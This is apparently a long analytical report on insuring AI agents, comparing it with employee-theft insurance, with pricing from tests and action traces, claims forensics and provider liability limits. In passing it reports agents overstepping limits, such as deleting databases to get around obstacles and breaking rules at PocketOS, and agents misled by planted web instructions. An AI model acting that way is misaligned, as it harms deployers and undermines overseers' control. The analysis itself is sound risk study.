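The 35% in this example is probably too low. According to SFAA, the fidelity industry has paid over $5.7 billion in losses since 2010 and about the same amount in expenses. If expenses equal claims, an insurer needs at least $2 of premium for each $1 of claims to break even before investment income. The policy in the example would then cost at least $3,500.

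State regulators publish loss ratios for fidelity insurance. The table compares those from the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation and the South Dakota Department of Labor and Regulation with the ratios for all property and casualty insurance in the same states. The broader ratios come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026).

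| State and year | Fidelity premiums earned | Fidelity losses | Fidelity loss ratio | Loss ratio, all lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2024 | $11.3 million | $293,000 | 2.6% | 62.9% |
| South Dakota, 2025 | $3.8 million | $271,000 | 7.2% | 42.4% |

These ratios leave out the cost of investigating claims, which matters for employee theft because someone has to reconstruct the scheme. Oregon's figure is also misleading because one insurer, Fidelity and Deposit Company of Maryland, reported losses of minus $2.6 million. Losses are negative when an insurer set aside too much for open claims the year before or recovered money on old ones, according to the notes to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *2025 Financial and Statistical Data Table F* (2026). Without that insurer, Oregon's ratio would be about 26%.

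Ratios for individual insurers are even less informative. In South Dakota they ranged from −478% to 826%, and the insurer with the highest ratio had earned only $6,257 in premiums.

National loss ratios are steadier. WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2025* (2024) cites SFAA data in which the five largest insurers, with more than half of all premiums, had loss ratios below 50%. Employee theft coverage is profitable, but a small state's ratio depends mostly on whether a large theft was discovered that year. A $1 million payment would have added about 9 percentage points to Oregon's ratio and 26 to South Dakota's.

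### Why a clean record tells an insurer little

The size of thefts varies enormously. In ACFE's 2026 study, for which examiners described the largest insider fraud they had recently investigated, the median loss was $104,000 and the mean was $1,457,000. The cheaper half of the cases can't have averaged more than the median, so their share of all the money lost was at most:

0.5 × $104,000 / $1,457,000 ≈ 3.6%

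The other half accounted for more than 96% of the money, and a few huge frauds probably made up most of that. Ordinary thefts are smaller than the ones examiners chose to describe, but an insurer faces the same difficulty. It can have hundreds of typical thefts in its claims file and still learn little about the losses that decide whether it makes money. A policy limit reduces this problem, because the employer bears any loss above it.

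An insurer learns even less from a single employer's record. Suppose the insurer thinks an applicant is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a loss, or careless, with an 8% chance. A careful business has a 95% chance of having no losses in ten years, and a careless one still has a 43% chance. After ten clean years, the probability that the applicant is careless falls only from 50% to 31%. The average yearly chance of a loss falls from 4.25% to about 2.9%, which lowers the premium for the example policy from about $5,700 to about $3,800.

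A real clean record is worth less than this, because the calculation assumes that the employer notices every theft, which FPPF did not.

Insurers therefore rely on the experience of many similar businesses. An insurer needs about 1,080 claims to estimate how often claims occur to within 5%, with 90% confidence. If each policy has a 2% chance of a claim per year, that means observing about 54,000 policies for a year each. The insurer would need more claims to estimate the average size of a loss.

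### Why AI agents have no usable history

Suppose the example policy covered an AI agent instead, and the insurer knew only that the yearly chance of a loss was between 0.5% and 8%. With the same loss sizes, the premium could be from about $670 to $10,800. An insurer that charged $2,700 when the true chance was 8% would pay out $7,000 a year per policy on average. If it charged $10,800, deployers with safe agents would have good reason to go without coverage, while those with riskier agents would stay.

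The insurer doesn't know the loss sizes either. If 15% of losses were $3 million instead of 5%, with correspondingly fewer $30,000 losses, the premium at a 2% chance of loss would rise from $2,700 to about $5,800.

Few claims exist to narrow these ranges. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that insurers do not yet have a history of closed claims for AI agents, so it tests its pricing method on simulated customers, real agent traces and public records of other losses.

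The claims that do arrive will go out of date quickly. At the growth rate that Trout and colleagues report, last year's claims would come from agents doing tasks an eighth as long as today's. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited coverage and expanding it as claims data improve, but Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI agents. They also think the worst incidents are getting more severe, because agents are becoming capable faster than they are becoming reliable.

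Insurers never learn of many incidents, because deployers have little reason to report a loss below the deductible. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share a database of policyholders' incidents and governments to require disclosure of severe ones. They also propose an anonymous, voluntary reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Better reporting would help, but an insurer also needs to know how many agents worked without an incident. Otherwise, it can't tell whether more reports mean that agents have become more dangerous or just more common.

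An AI agent may make more payments in a month than a clerk makes in years. An insurer can therefore learn how often the agent makes small mistakes sooner than it could for an employee, though rare, expensive failures remain hard to estimate.

### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data" that would partly stand in for the claims data used in ordinary pricing. An insurer would combine the expected loss with the agent's specifications and safeguards, the deployer's sector, and an extra charge for failures that many customers could share.

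Suppose an agent makes 50,000 payments a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong in tests. If the deployer's controls catch 98% of those 50 errors, the insurer should expect one wrong payment to get through each year. Unlike an underwriter who rates bookkeepers, the insurer can rerun the tests when the model provider releases an update and change the price within days, without waiting for new claims.

The method works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If an agent makes 50,000 payments a year and has a 2% yearly chance of a loss, it averages about one loss per 2.5 million payments. A tester would need about 7.5 million test payments without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent's loss rate was no higher than that. Few insurers would pay for such a test, and the provider might replace the model before it ended.

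The insurer would instead have to infer the chance of a large loss from the number of small mistakes. That is reasonable if both have the same cause. For example, an agent that often misreads amounts will probably misread a very large one eventually. But an agent's accuracy on invoices is weak evidence of whether it would delete a database to get around an obstacle. Red teaming can show that such a failure is possible, but the insurer can't use the testers' success rate to estimate how often it will happen in ordinary work, because the testers are trying to provoke it.

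A deployer whose premium depends on a test also has a reason to tune its agent to that test. The insurer would need to keep some of the tasks secret and change them regularly.

### Pricing from an agent's traces

Xu and colleagues propose basing the premium on what an agent does rather than on which model it uses. Their unit of insurance is an episode, in which one customer gives the agent one task and the agent leaves a trace. The same command can be harmless on a test system and disastrous on a company's live accounts, so a single price for every user of a model would be badly wrong for most of them.

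Their formula for the insurer's expected payment is:

expected payment = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, S its size, D the deductible and C the limit. The final term is the average payment per loss, which was $87,500 in the example policy. The customer keeps a share ρ of the loss, and v is a discount factor based on how clearly the trace shows that the agent caused it. With v at 0.8 and ρ at 0.2, the expected payment on the example policy falls from $1,750 to $1,120.

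The discount v would give a deployer with poor logs a lower premium, because the deployer could prove fewer of its claims. An insurer that wanted better logs would have to require them separately.

To estimate p, the method scores every action in the trace. An action's score is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of how much damage it could do, the uncertainty, the timing and how clearly any harm could be traced to the agent from the log. Reading a file has an irreversibility of 0, sending an outside email 0.8, making a committed payment 0.9 and permanent deletion 1. The method then combines the average action score with the scores of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a probability.

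In one of the paper's examples, an agent repairs some code and then migrates a customer's live database, with $29,200 at stake. Only two of its ten actions change anything, and the migration accounts for most of the risk. The method gives a 22.1% chance of failure and an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake, which few customers would pay to insure one task. It is higher than the expected loss because it also includes 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, plus small charges for costs.

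The example also shows how sensitive the method is to small choices. Under the paper's general rule, the trace score should include an average over the riskiest fifth of the actions, which here means two, but the calculation uses only the migration. Averaging the two would reduce the chance of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The conversion from scores to probabilities uses default settings, which assign a 4.7% chance of failure to a session in which the agent has only read files.

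### What Xu and colleagues simulated and what they observed

Xu and colleagues report several encouraging results, but none of them uses actual insurance losses from AI agents.

| Result | Agent's actions | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error falls from $17,700 to $569 | Simulated | Simulated |
| Expert review leaves 295 of 300 labels unchanged | Real | Assigned by rules |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases falls by 72% | Real | Assigned by rules, with an assumed benefit from review |
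| Risk score gives some warning of failed tasks | Real | None, only whether the task succeeded |

The fall in pricing error was measured in 25,000 simulated episodes. The simulator gave each episode a hidden chance of failure and generated the agent's actions from it, with some random noise, so a method that reads the actions can largely recover that chance. The result shows that the formula works when traces are informative, but it can't show that traces from real agents are informative.

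Xu and colleagues also compare their pricing with a very crude alternative, a single price for every customer. They find that it would overcharge low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharge financial ones by up to $55,000. These figures can be calculated from their assumptions about each type of task, without any traces. Financial episodes have a 15% chance of failure and an average loss of $501,000 when they fail, so they cost about $75,000 each. The other three types cost between about $300 and $2,900. With equal numbers of each, a flat price would be about $20,000. An insurer would remove most of this unfairness by charging according to what the agent is for, just as crime insurers already charge by type of business.

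The expert audit used real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work. A second expert checked already filled-in labels and changed five of the 300. Because people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, this is weaker evidence than two experts reaching the same labels independently. The reasoning behind the loss was fully endorsed for only 53.7% of the traces and at least partly endorsed for the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts.

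The 72% reduction comes from 1,000 of these coding traces. A simulated control sent an episode for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. It sent 18.8% of episodes for review and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to about $3,100. Stopping the agent whenever it used a dangerous type of tool was less efficient, since it affected 25.7% of episodes and only reduced that average to about $5,000. This is a good argument for choosing reviews by cost as well as by type of action. But no reviewer actually stopped any of these agents, and the size of the reduction depends on how much loss the researchers assumed a review would prevent. Pricing alone didn't reduce these losses, since a premium only moves the cost to the insurer.

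The test closest to real evidence measured how well the risk score predicted which coding tasks failed. On 5,000 real traces, the score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the simulation, the score closely tracked the hidden chance of failure, with a rank correlation of 0.948. An insurer should expect results nearer to the 64%, and a failed coding task is still very different from a claim. In some customer service tasks, failures may even score as less risky than successes, because an agent can fail by doing too little.

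### Why only agents in a defined role can be priced

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. They support this with a theorem about how many past episodes an insurer needs before trace-based prices beat a single price. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is:

n ≈ B⁴R⁴d / Δ²

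B is the largest possible loss, R is the upper limit on the size of a trace's measurements, and d is the number of features the insurer must consider. Δ measures how much expected cost differs among customers with the same product. Doubling the number of features doubles the history the insurer needs, and doubling the largest possible loss multiplies it by 16. Limits on tools and steps keep d small for an agent in a defined role, but d has no natural limit for a general-purpose agent, which may do anything.

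An insurer could use machine learning to reduce a general-purpose agent's traces to a few features. Xu and colleagues agree, but argue that an adjuster could not explain why a trace fell into one price group, and the customer would not know which activities the premium covered. This objection is more about contracts than statistics, and it is the more persuasive part of their argument. Fidelity insurers, by contrast, know roughly what a bookkeeper does before they quote a premium.

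The theorem assumes that past and future episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. A model update breaks the second assumption even if the agent's role stays the same. So although a defined role makes a usable loss history possible, the insurer still has to rebuild part of it when the model changes.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to deal with uncertain prices. Under its Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments to AI agents, the firm supplying the agent puts up part of the money at risk. A third party holds the user's fee until someone confirms that the agent did the job. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, as in a currency exchange, an underwriter can also offer coverage for that one job.

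The underwriter quotes a premium to the user and asks the supplier for collateral, which the supplier loses if the agent fails in a way the policy covers. In one example, a user wants to exchange $10, and the underwriter asks for a $0.20 premium and $1 of collateral. If either party refuses, the user must sign to accept the whole risk before the job can go ahead. The supplier's collateral resembles the promise that a clerk's relative once gave an employer.

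The premium covers what remains after the collateral:

premium = p × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)

M is the amount at risk, p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, and λ is a margin for expenses, capital and profit. Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. They chose the figures to test the mechanism, not to match real failure rates. The table shows the results when the underwriter knew the true chance of failure for every job.

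| Margin (λ) | Share of jobs where users chose coverage | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% | 61% | −$1,412 |
| 1.0 (100%) | 12.6% | 24% | Positive |

With a 10% margin, the underwriter finished with $3,419. Its best result was $9,431, at a margin of 60%. Higher margins earned more on each job but drove away customers.

In the model used by Hua, Peng and colleagues, a fair premium exactly equals the expected payment, so an underwriter with zero margin should break even on average. Its insolvency in this run was bad luck, and different random numbers could have produced a surplus. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude instead that a fair premium was too small to cover the largest losses. Their practical lesson is still right, because an insurer with no margin and no capital cannot pay when claims exceed premiums, and it has no money for staff.

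Misjudging the risk was far more damaging than charging no margin. When the simulated underwriter missed every risky job, it estimated p as zero, charged nothing for coverage, and lost $67,483. Coverage rose to 82% of jobs and users' losses fell sharply, which would have looked like success until the claims arrived.

Xu and colleagues tested a premium of this kind in their own simulation and found it much too low. Premiums covered claims and administrative costs in at most 4.5% of the runs, even with a margin of up to 100%. For the database migration, the premium was $3,732, below the expected loss of $6,453. Such a premium can be enough if the underwriter holds collateral for the rest, so the comparison makes the standard look worse than it is. The comparison is fair for a deployer that runs its own agent, since no outside supplier puts up collateral.

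Their preferred premium, which included a charge for the worst outcomes, did better but was still risky. Premiums covered costs in 23.8% of runs when the charge was 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, and in 79.8% when it was 100%. Fewer customers bought coverage at the higher price. The simulated insurers had no capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), though real insurers would have both.

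An insurer that can't estimate the chance of a loss can reduce the cost of a wrong estimate by lowering the policy limit. If it prices the example policy for a 2% chance of loss when the true chance is 8%, a $1 million limit means it collects $2,700 and pays out $7,000 a year on average. With a $100,000 limit, it collects about $920 and pays out $2,400. The premium is too low by about the same percentage in both cases, but the average yearly shortfall falls from about $4,300 to $1,500. The lower limit also makes coverage cheaper for the deployer, but the deployer would have to bear almost all of a $3 million loss.

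## Investigating a loss and recovering the money

An employee theft claim begins when the employer discovers the loss and can continue long after the insurer pays, while the insurer tries to recover its money from the thief. An AI agent may leave better evidence than a thief does, but it has no money for the insurer to recover.

### From discovery to payment

Under the Insurance Services Office's current form, an employer discovers a loss when a designated person first learns of facts that would lead a reasonable person to assume that a covered loss has happened or will happen, even if the amount isn't yet known. The employer must notify the insurer as soon as possible and send a sworn proof of loss within 120 days. It must also produce its records and, if the insurer asks, answer questions under oath. The employer can't sue until 90 days after filing the proof of loss, and it must sue within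 two years of discovering the loss.

The insurer then checks when the thief worked for the employer, whether the employer knew of earlier thefts, and which coverage limits applied each year. For complex claims, both sides often hire forensic accountants, who reconstruct the scheme from bank records, ledgers and emails and calculate how much of the claimed loss the documents support. Lewis and colleagues, who work on such investigations, say the date of discovery is often in dispute because an employer that reports late can lose its claim. They also say insurers often ask how the employer has changed its controls before deciding whether to keep covering it.

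Many policies require the employer to file a criminal complaint. The ISO form requires the employer to report some crimes, such as burglary, to the police, but not employee theft.

In ACFE's 2026 study, victims told an insurer about the fraud in only 7% of cases. Many victims probably had no coverage or had lost less than their deductible, but some may have missed a payment they were entitled to.

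### Discovery and loss-sustained policies

Crime policies come in two versions. A discovery policy covers losses that the employer discovers while the policy is in force, however long ago the theft happened. A loss-sustained policy covers thefts that happen while it is in force. After cancellation, the employer has up to a year to discover a loss under a loss-sustained policy, but only 60 days under a discovery policy. Under both, this extra time ends as soon as replacement coverage begins.

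Many thefts last for years, so the loss-sustained form has rules for losses that span several policies. If the same insurer issued them all without a gap, it pays for the whole period, up to the highest single limit. In one example from the Insurance Services Office, a business loses $175,000 under its current policy, which has a $125,000 limit, and $75,000 under the previous one, which had a $150,000 limit. The insurer pays $125,000 for the current period and $25,000 for the earlier one, for a total of $150,000, the higher of the two limits. A discovery policy with the current policy's terms would pay $125,000 in total. If a different company had issued the earlier policy, the current insurer would cover the earlier thefts only up to the lower of the two limits.

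For AI agents, the choice between the two versions matters because logs can contain evidence of losses that nobody has looked for yet. Anthropic found one of its January 2026 incidents only in August. Suppose a deployer suffered a covered loss that January, canceled its policy at the end of the month, bought no replacement and discovered the loss in August. A loss-sustained policy would still pay, but a discovery policy would not.

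The discovery version also lets new customers exploit the insurer. A deployer that has never searched its logs could buy a policy, then search them and claim for old losses. An employer could do the same with its accounts, but an audit is slow and expensive, while a program can search a year of logs quickly. An insurer could prevent this by excluding acts before a fixed date or by requiring the search as part of the application.

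### Who notices a fraud

A typical fraud in ACFE's study ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, and management review 13%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds. Customers provided another 21% of the tips and vendors 11%. Automated monitoring of transactions and data uncovered only about 3% of the frauds.

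Frauds discovered later tend to cause larger losses. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Seniority explains some of this difference, because owners and executives can steal more each month and their frauds lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for ordinary employees.

Colleagues can notice warning signs that never appear in the accounts. According to ACFE, 39% of the perpetrators were living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. These signs are limited evidence because many honest employees also have money trouble, but an AI agent doesn't show them at all.

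A company that replaces most of its accounts department with agents also loses the people who would have reported a suspicion. Customers and suppliers can still complain, but they are less likely to report errors in their favor. A supplier will call within weeks about a missing payment but has less reason to mention that it was paid twice.

Some losses caused by AI agents can be discovered without an informant. A deleted database, like the ones at PocketOS, is obvious as soon as someone tries to use the data. A colleague's suspicion would be more useful for catching an agent that sends many small payments to the wrong place.

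Complete logs would contain the evidence of those payments, but someone would have to find it. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, of which 100 are unauthorized. A monitoring program catches 95% of the unauthorized actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The program raises about 10,100 alerts, of which fewer than one in 100 are correct. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. The deployer could save time by starting with large payments and permanent deletions, but would then probably miss the small payments.

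Logs therefore make up for the lack of human colleagues only if the deployer pays to have them searched. Even then, a monitoring program checks for problems its designers anticipated, so it may miss something that a colleague might notice as odd without knowing which rule it breaks.

### Proving what an agent did and why

To claim for agent misconduct, a deployer would have to prove what the agent did and what it had permission to do. Under a trigger based on written authority, that proof could be enough for payment. The insurer also needs to know what caused the misconduct if the policy excludes some causes, or if it wants to recover its payment from someone else.

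| Cause of the loss | Evidence that would support it | Whom the insurer could pursue |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the model | The model makes the same mistake without the deployer's software and instructions | The model provider, as far as its contract allows |
| The deployer's configuration | The mistake depends on the deployer's instructions, data or permissions | Usually nobody, because the deployer is the insured |
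| An outsider's planted instruction | A saved copy of the page or message that contained it | The attacker, if anyone can identify them |

Trout and colleagues regard this forensic work as the central difficulty in agent claims. They want deployers to record the agent's tool calls, inputs, outputs, software version and data sources. An adjuster could then compare these records with the deployer's test results and its promises to the insurer. Without the records, the adjuster would have "little more than the policyholder's own narrative".

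To separate a fault in the model from a fault in the configuration, investigators can run the same inputs through the model without the deployer's software around it. They can also check any data the deployer used to train the model further, the documents the agent retrieved, and whether its instructions put inappropriate pressure on it. Suppose the model alone makes the mistake in 3 of 100 runs, and the deployer's full system makes it in 40. The share of failures due to the deployer's setup is:

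(0.40 − 0.03) / 0.40 = 92.5%

Such a test is possible only if the deployer saved the exact inputs and the provider still offers the same version of the model. The test measures how often the system fails, which is strong evidence about the cause of a particular failure but not proof.

A planted instruction can be even harder to prove afterwards. Trout and colleagues point out that the web page that misled the agent may have changed or disappeared, and that the deployer doesn't control it. The only reliable evidence may be a copy of what the agent read, saved at the time.

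Investigators might one day examine the model's internal processing to find out why it acted as it did. Trout and colleagues doubt this will be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and providers would have to give outsiders extensive access to their models. Providers also hold many of the records of how customers use their models, so an insurer without its own copies might have to request evidence from the provider it plans to sue.

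Some losses have more than one cause, however good the records are. At PocketOS, the agent broke rules and had excessive permissions, and either alone might have done no harm. Employee theft insurers mostly avoid this problem because they pay for a theft even if weak controls made it easy, as long as the employer described those controls truthfully. An insurer of AI agents could do the same, and investigate the cause only when it had a realistic chance of recovering money.

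Trout and colleagues instead recommend that insurers exclude losses that come from failures of the underlying model. They accept that nobody could enforce this exclusion without good logs. Since an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, missing logs could hurt the insurer as much as the deployer.

They also worry that lawyers will discourage thorough investigations because the findings could become evidence of negligence. A deployer claiming for its own loss has less reason to hide the findings, since it needs them to get paid. But if the incident also harmed customers, the same findings could help them sue. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require or encourage a structured report before settling a major claim.

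### Recovering money from a thief

After paying a claim, the insurer takes over the employer's right to recover the money from the thief, which is called subrogation. Under the Insurance Services Office's form, any money recovered, minus the costs of recovery, goes first to the employer for any covered loss above what the insurer paid, then to the insurer, and last to the employer for its deductible.

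Under the ISO rule, the $80,000 that FPPF's controller repaid would go to the insurer, because it had covered the whole loss. If FPPF had kept its old, lower coverage limit, the company would have received all $80,000.

ACFE found that 56% of victim organizations recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of their loss and 15% recovered all of it. Only 25% filed a civil suit. Of those suits, 82% ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim, but employers probably sue mainly when the thief still has assets to recover.

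Losing this source of money would therefore not make insurance for AI agents much more expensive. In the earlier pricing example, the insurer expected to pay $1,750 a year. If it usually recovered 10% of its payments from thieves, its net cost would be $1,575. Without those recoveries, the premium would have to rise by about $270.

The loss of deterrence could matter more. In ACFE's study, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Of those referrals, 72% led to a conviction, so roughly 39% of all cases ended in one. Referrals have fallen from 69% of cases in the 2008 study. Among employers that made no referral, 51% thought internal discipline was sufficient and 35% feared bad publicity. These figures don't measure how many employees stay honest because they fear being caught.

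An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, and nobody can prosecute it. The deployer can shut it down, but this doesn't change how the same model behaves at other companies. The model's provider can change that behavior by retraining the model, which may prevent more losses than punishing one thief would. But the provider first has to learn about the incident and find a fix that works beyond the cases used in retraining.

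The insurer may still be able to recover the money from whoever received it. An embezzler has often spent it by the time anyone notices. If an agent pays an honest supplier twice, the supplier will usually have to return the second payment. A criminal who hijacked the agent will move the money quickly. The insurer's chances therefore depend heavily on what caused the loss and how soon the deployer notices it.

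### What provider contracts leave for the insurer

If the money is gone and the model was at fault, the insurer can try to recover from the model provider or from the company that sold the agent. The insurer generally has only the deployer's rights, and the deployer has usually signed most of those away in its contracts. Signing them away before a loss doesn't breach the ISO form, which forbids the employer to impair its rights of recovery only after a loss.

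Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* show how little may be recoverable from an AI provider. The company provides its services and their outputs "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether an output needs human review. Neither side can recover indirect losses, lost profits or lost data from the other. For other losses, each side's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies even to negligence, as far as the law permits.

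Suppose a deployer pays Anthropic $3,000 a month, and its agent sends $1 million to accounts from which nobody can recover it. The insurer pays the claim and can then recover at most $36,000 from Anthropic, which is a year's fees and 3.6% of the loss. It would first have to show in arbitration that the model was at fault and that the loss was direct, and the arbitration could easily cost more than $36,000. If the agent had deleted a database instead, the insurer could probably recover nothing, because of the exclusion for lost data.

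Anthropic also promises to defend a customer against third parties' claims that the customer's use of the service, or its output, violated their intellectual property rights, and to pay any judgment. Its liability limit doesn't apply to this promise, but the promise doesn't cover a deployer's loss when an agent misdirects the deployer's own money.

The terms may also obstruct recovery, because they bar customers from assigning their rights without Anthropic's consent, while the ISO form requires the employer to transfer its rights of recovery to the insurer. Anthropic could argue that the transfer is invalid. The insurer would reply that subrogation arises by law once it has paid, and it might well win, but a $36,000 claim may not justify the dispute.

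Other providers have similar terms. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that the major enterprise AI providers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, don't guarantee that their outputs are accurate, exclude consequential losses and typically limit damages to 12 months' fees. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas. This matters for agents because companies often release new features as betas first.

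A deployer that buys a finished agent from a software vendor may be no better off. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), a supplier's disclaimers often leave the customer with the loss when an agent authorizes a wrong payment, even if the customer configured it correctly. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* describes a broader disclaimer from the software company Docker, which rejects liability for any action by an AI agent, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". Docker's customers must also defend it against third parties' claims over what agents do, so after an incident a deployer could have to pay for its supplier's defense.

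Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. Vorys' *Agentic AI Sliding Toward Services on the Contracting Spectrum* suggests adapting the promise of "good and workmanlike" performance from contracts for human services. The contract could also set targets for results, such as the accuracy of the charges on invoices an agent sends. Either promise would make it easier to prove that the supplier broke the contract, but the insurer would recover little more unless the customer also negotiated a higher liability limit.

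An insurer can read these contracts before it sets the premium. It could charge less when the provider accepts liability for unauthorized payments up to, say, $500,000, or has put up a deposit that the insurer can claim. If the deployer is on standard terms, the insurer should assume that it will recover almost nothing from the provider, which also has less financial reason to prevent the loss.

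## Whether insurance makes the deployer more careful or less

A model provider on standard terms bears almost none of the loss when its model fails, and a fully insured deployer bears none of the covered loss. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how insurance affects how careful people are. They generally find that the effect depends on what the insurer can observe and how much of the loss the policyholder bears.

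### When coverage weakens care

Shavell analyzed how insurance affects customers' care in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) and restated the results for liability insurance in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). If the insurer can't observe care, full coverage removes the financial reason to take any, so customers usually do better with a policy that leaves them part of the loss. If the insurer can observe care and adjusts the premium to match, customers can have full coverage and still take every precaution that is worth its cost.

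Suppose a deployer's payment agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a control that costs $20,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The control would reduce the expected annual loss by $40,000, from $50,000 to $10,000, so an uninsured deployer should buy it.

With insurance, the deployer gets only part of that saving. If D is the deductible and the insurer gives a discount for the control, the deployer's share is:

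deployer's saving = (5% − 1%) × D + discount

| Insurance | Deployer's expected saving | Is the $20,000 control worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | Yes |
| Full coverage, flat premium | $0 | No |
| $250,000 deductible, flat premium | $10,000 | No |
| $500,000 deductible, flat premium | $20,000 | It breaks even |
| $250,000 deductible, $10,000 discount | $20,000 | It breaks even |

The fully insured deployer doesn't end up better off by skipping the control, because an insurer that expects customers to skip it must charge at least $50,000. If the deployer could commit to using the control, the insurer could charge $10,000, and the deployer would pay $30,000 in total for the premium and the control. Both sides would therefore benefit from terms that make the commitment credible.

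A large deductible is one such term. In an example from Shavell, a customer faces a possible $100,000 liability and can spend $1,000 on a precaution that reduces its likelihood from 10% to 7%. The customer prefers taking the precaution and buying $60,000 of coverage for $4,200 to buying full coverage for $10,000. Shavell notes that this doesn't always work, because some customers would have to keep so much risk that they would rather buy more coverage and skip the precaution. A small business might well make that choice if the alternative were a $500,000 deductible.

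A discount leaves less risk with the deployer, but the insurer must be able to check that the control exists and stays on. With the $250,000 deductible, the control saves the insurer $30,000 a year in expected claims. Before the cost of checking, any discount between $10,000 and $30,000 would benefit both sides. The control's total benefit exceeds its cost by $20,000, so if checking costs more than that, no discount would benefit both.

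The insurer can also check for precautions after a loss. Shavell explains that a policy can preserve the incentive to take them by denying coverage to a customer who skipped a required one. A deployer that skipped the control would save $20,000 but face a 5% chance of bearing the whole $1 million. Secure logs make this practical for AI agents, because the insurer can use them to check whether human approval was switched on when the loss happened. But such a term can't change the behavior of a customer who doesn't know about it, like the Wisconsin farmers who signed a promise of monthly inspections without reading it.

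Some kinds of care also can't be written into a contract. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) gives the example of a car insurance policy, which doesn't specify how attentive the driver must be. An insurer can require a person to approve an AI agent's large payments but can't easily make that person think about each one. A deductible gives the deployer a reason to care whether they do.

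Crime policies already exclude lost income and most other indirect losses, so the employer bears them. If the $1 million loss also caused $300,000 of uninsured disruption, a deployer with the $250,000 deductible would bear $550,000, and the control would save it 4% of that, or $22,000. The control would then be worth buying without any discount.

The best way to share a loss also depends on whether a control makes losses rarer or smaller. Parra and Winter explain that a deductible is best when care affects only how likely a loss is. When care affects only the size of the loss, the best policy covers losses in full up to some amount and covers larger ones only partly. Backups make losses smaller but not rarer. If a backup would reduce a $1 million loss to $200,000, a deployer with a $50,000 deductible pays $50,000 either way and gains nothing from the backup. If the deployer also had to bear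 20% of any loss above $200,000, the backup would save it $160,000.

Higher premiums after a claim also give deployers a reason to take care, but probably a weak one. Parra and Winter suggest that these increases work because a loss leads the insurer to judge the customer a higher risk. In the earlier example of careful and careless businesses, a loss in the first year would raise the premium from about $5,700 to about $10,200. Even if the increase lasted five years, it would total only $22,500. The increases would have to total $500,000 to justify the $20,000 control on their own. For an AI agent, the increases might be smaller still, because the deployer could argue that it had since replaced the model.

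### Riskier deployers and riskier work

Adverse selection can leave an insurer with only its riskiest customers. Three deployers might each face a possible $1 million loss, with yearly chances of 1%, 3% and 5%. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average expected loss of $30,000. Each deployer will pay up to one and a half times its own expected loss. The safest one will pay at most $15,000, so it goes without insurance. The premium then rises to $40,000, the average expected loss of the other two. The middle deployer still buys insurance because it will pay up to $45,000. If its maximum were $39,000, it would leave too, and the insurer would cover only the most dangerous agent.

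Performance tests can reduce this problem by letting a safe deployer prove that it deserves a lower price, but the insurer can't learn from them what the deployer will ask the agent to do next month.

A deployer can keep every control in place and still give an insured agent riskier work. Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. A deployer that follows this rule will accept tasks that are too dangerous if the premium is the same for every task. For example, letting an agent send payments as well as prepare them might save $60,000 a year in wages but add 8 percentage points to the chance of a $1 million loss. That adds $80,000 to the expected loss, so an uninsured deployer should refuse. An insured deployer with a $250,000 deductible bears only $20,000 of that expected loss, so it goes ahead.

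Insurers can deal with overly broad permissions more easily than with inattentive supervision, because they can check what an agent has permission to do. They could cover only listed tasks or charge more for wider permissions.

Insurance may also increase the use of agents overall. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing AI adoption for fear of errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for the risks of advanced AI. Coverage is useful when it lets a nervous business give agents work whose benefits exceed its risks. But some of that fear is justified, and wider use can cancel out the gains from better controls. A thousand agents with a 1% chance of a loss will cause, on average, as many losses as 200 agents with a 5% chance.

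### What the model provider would gain from a safer model

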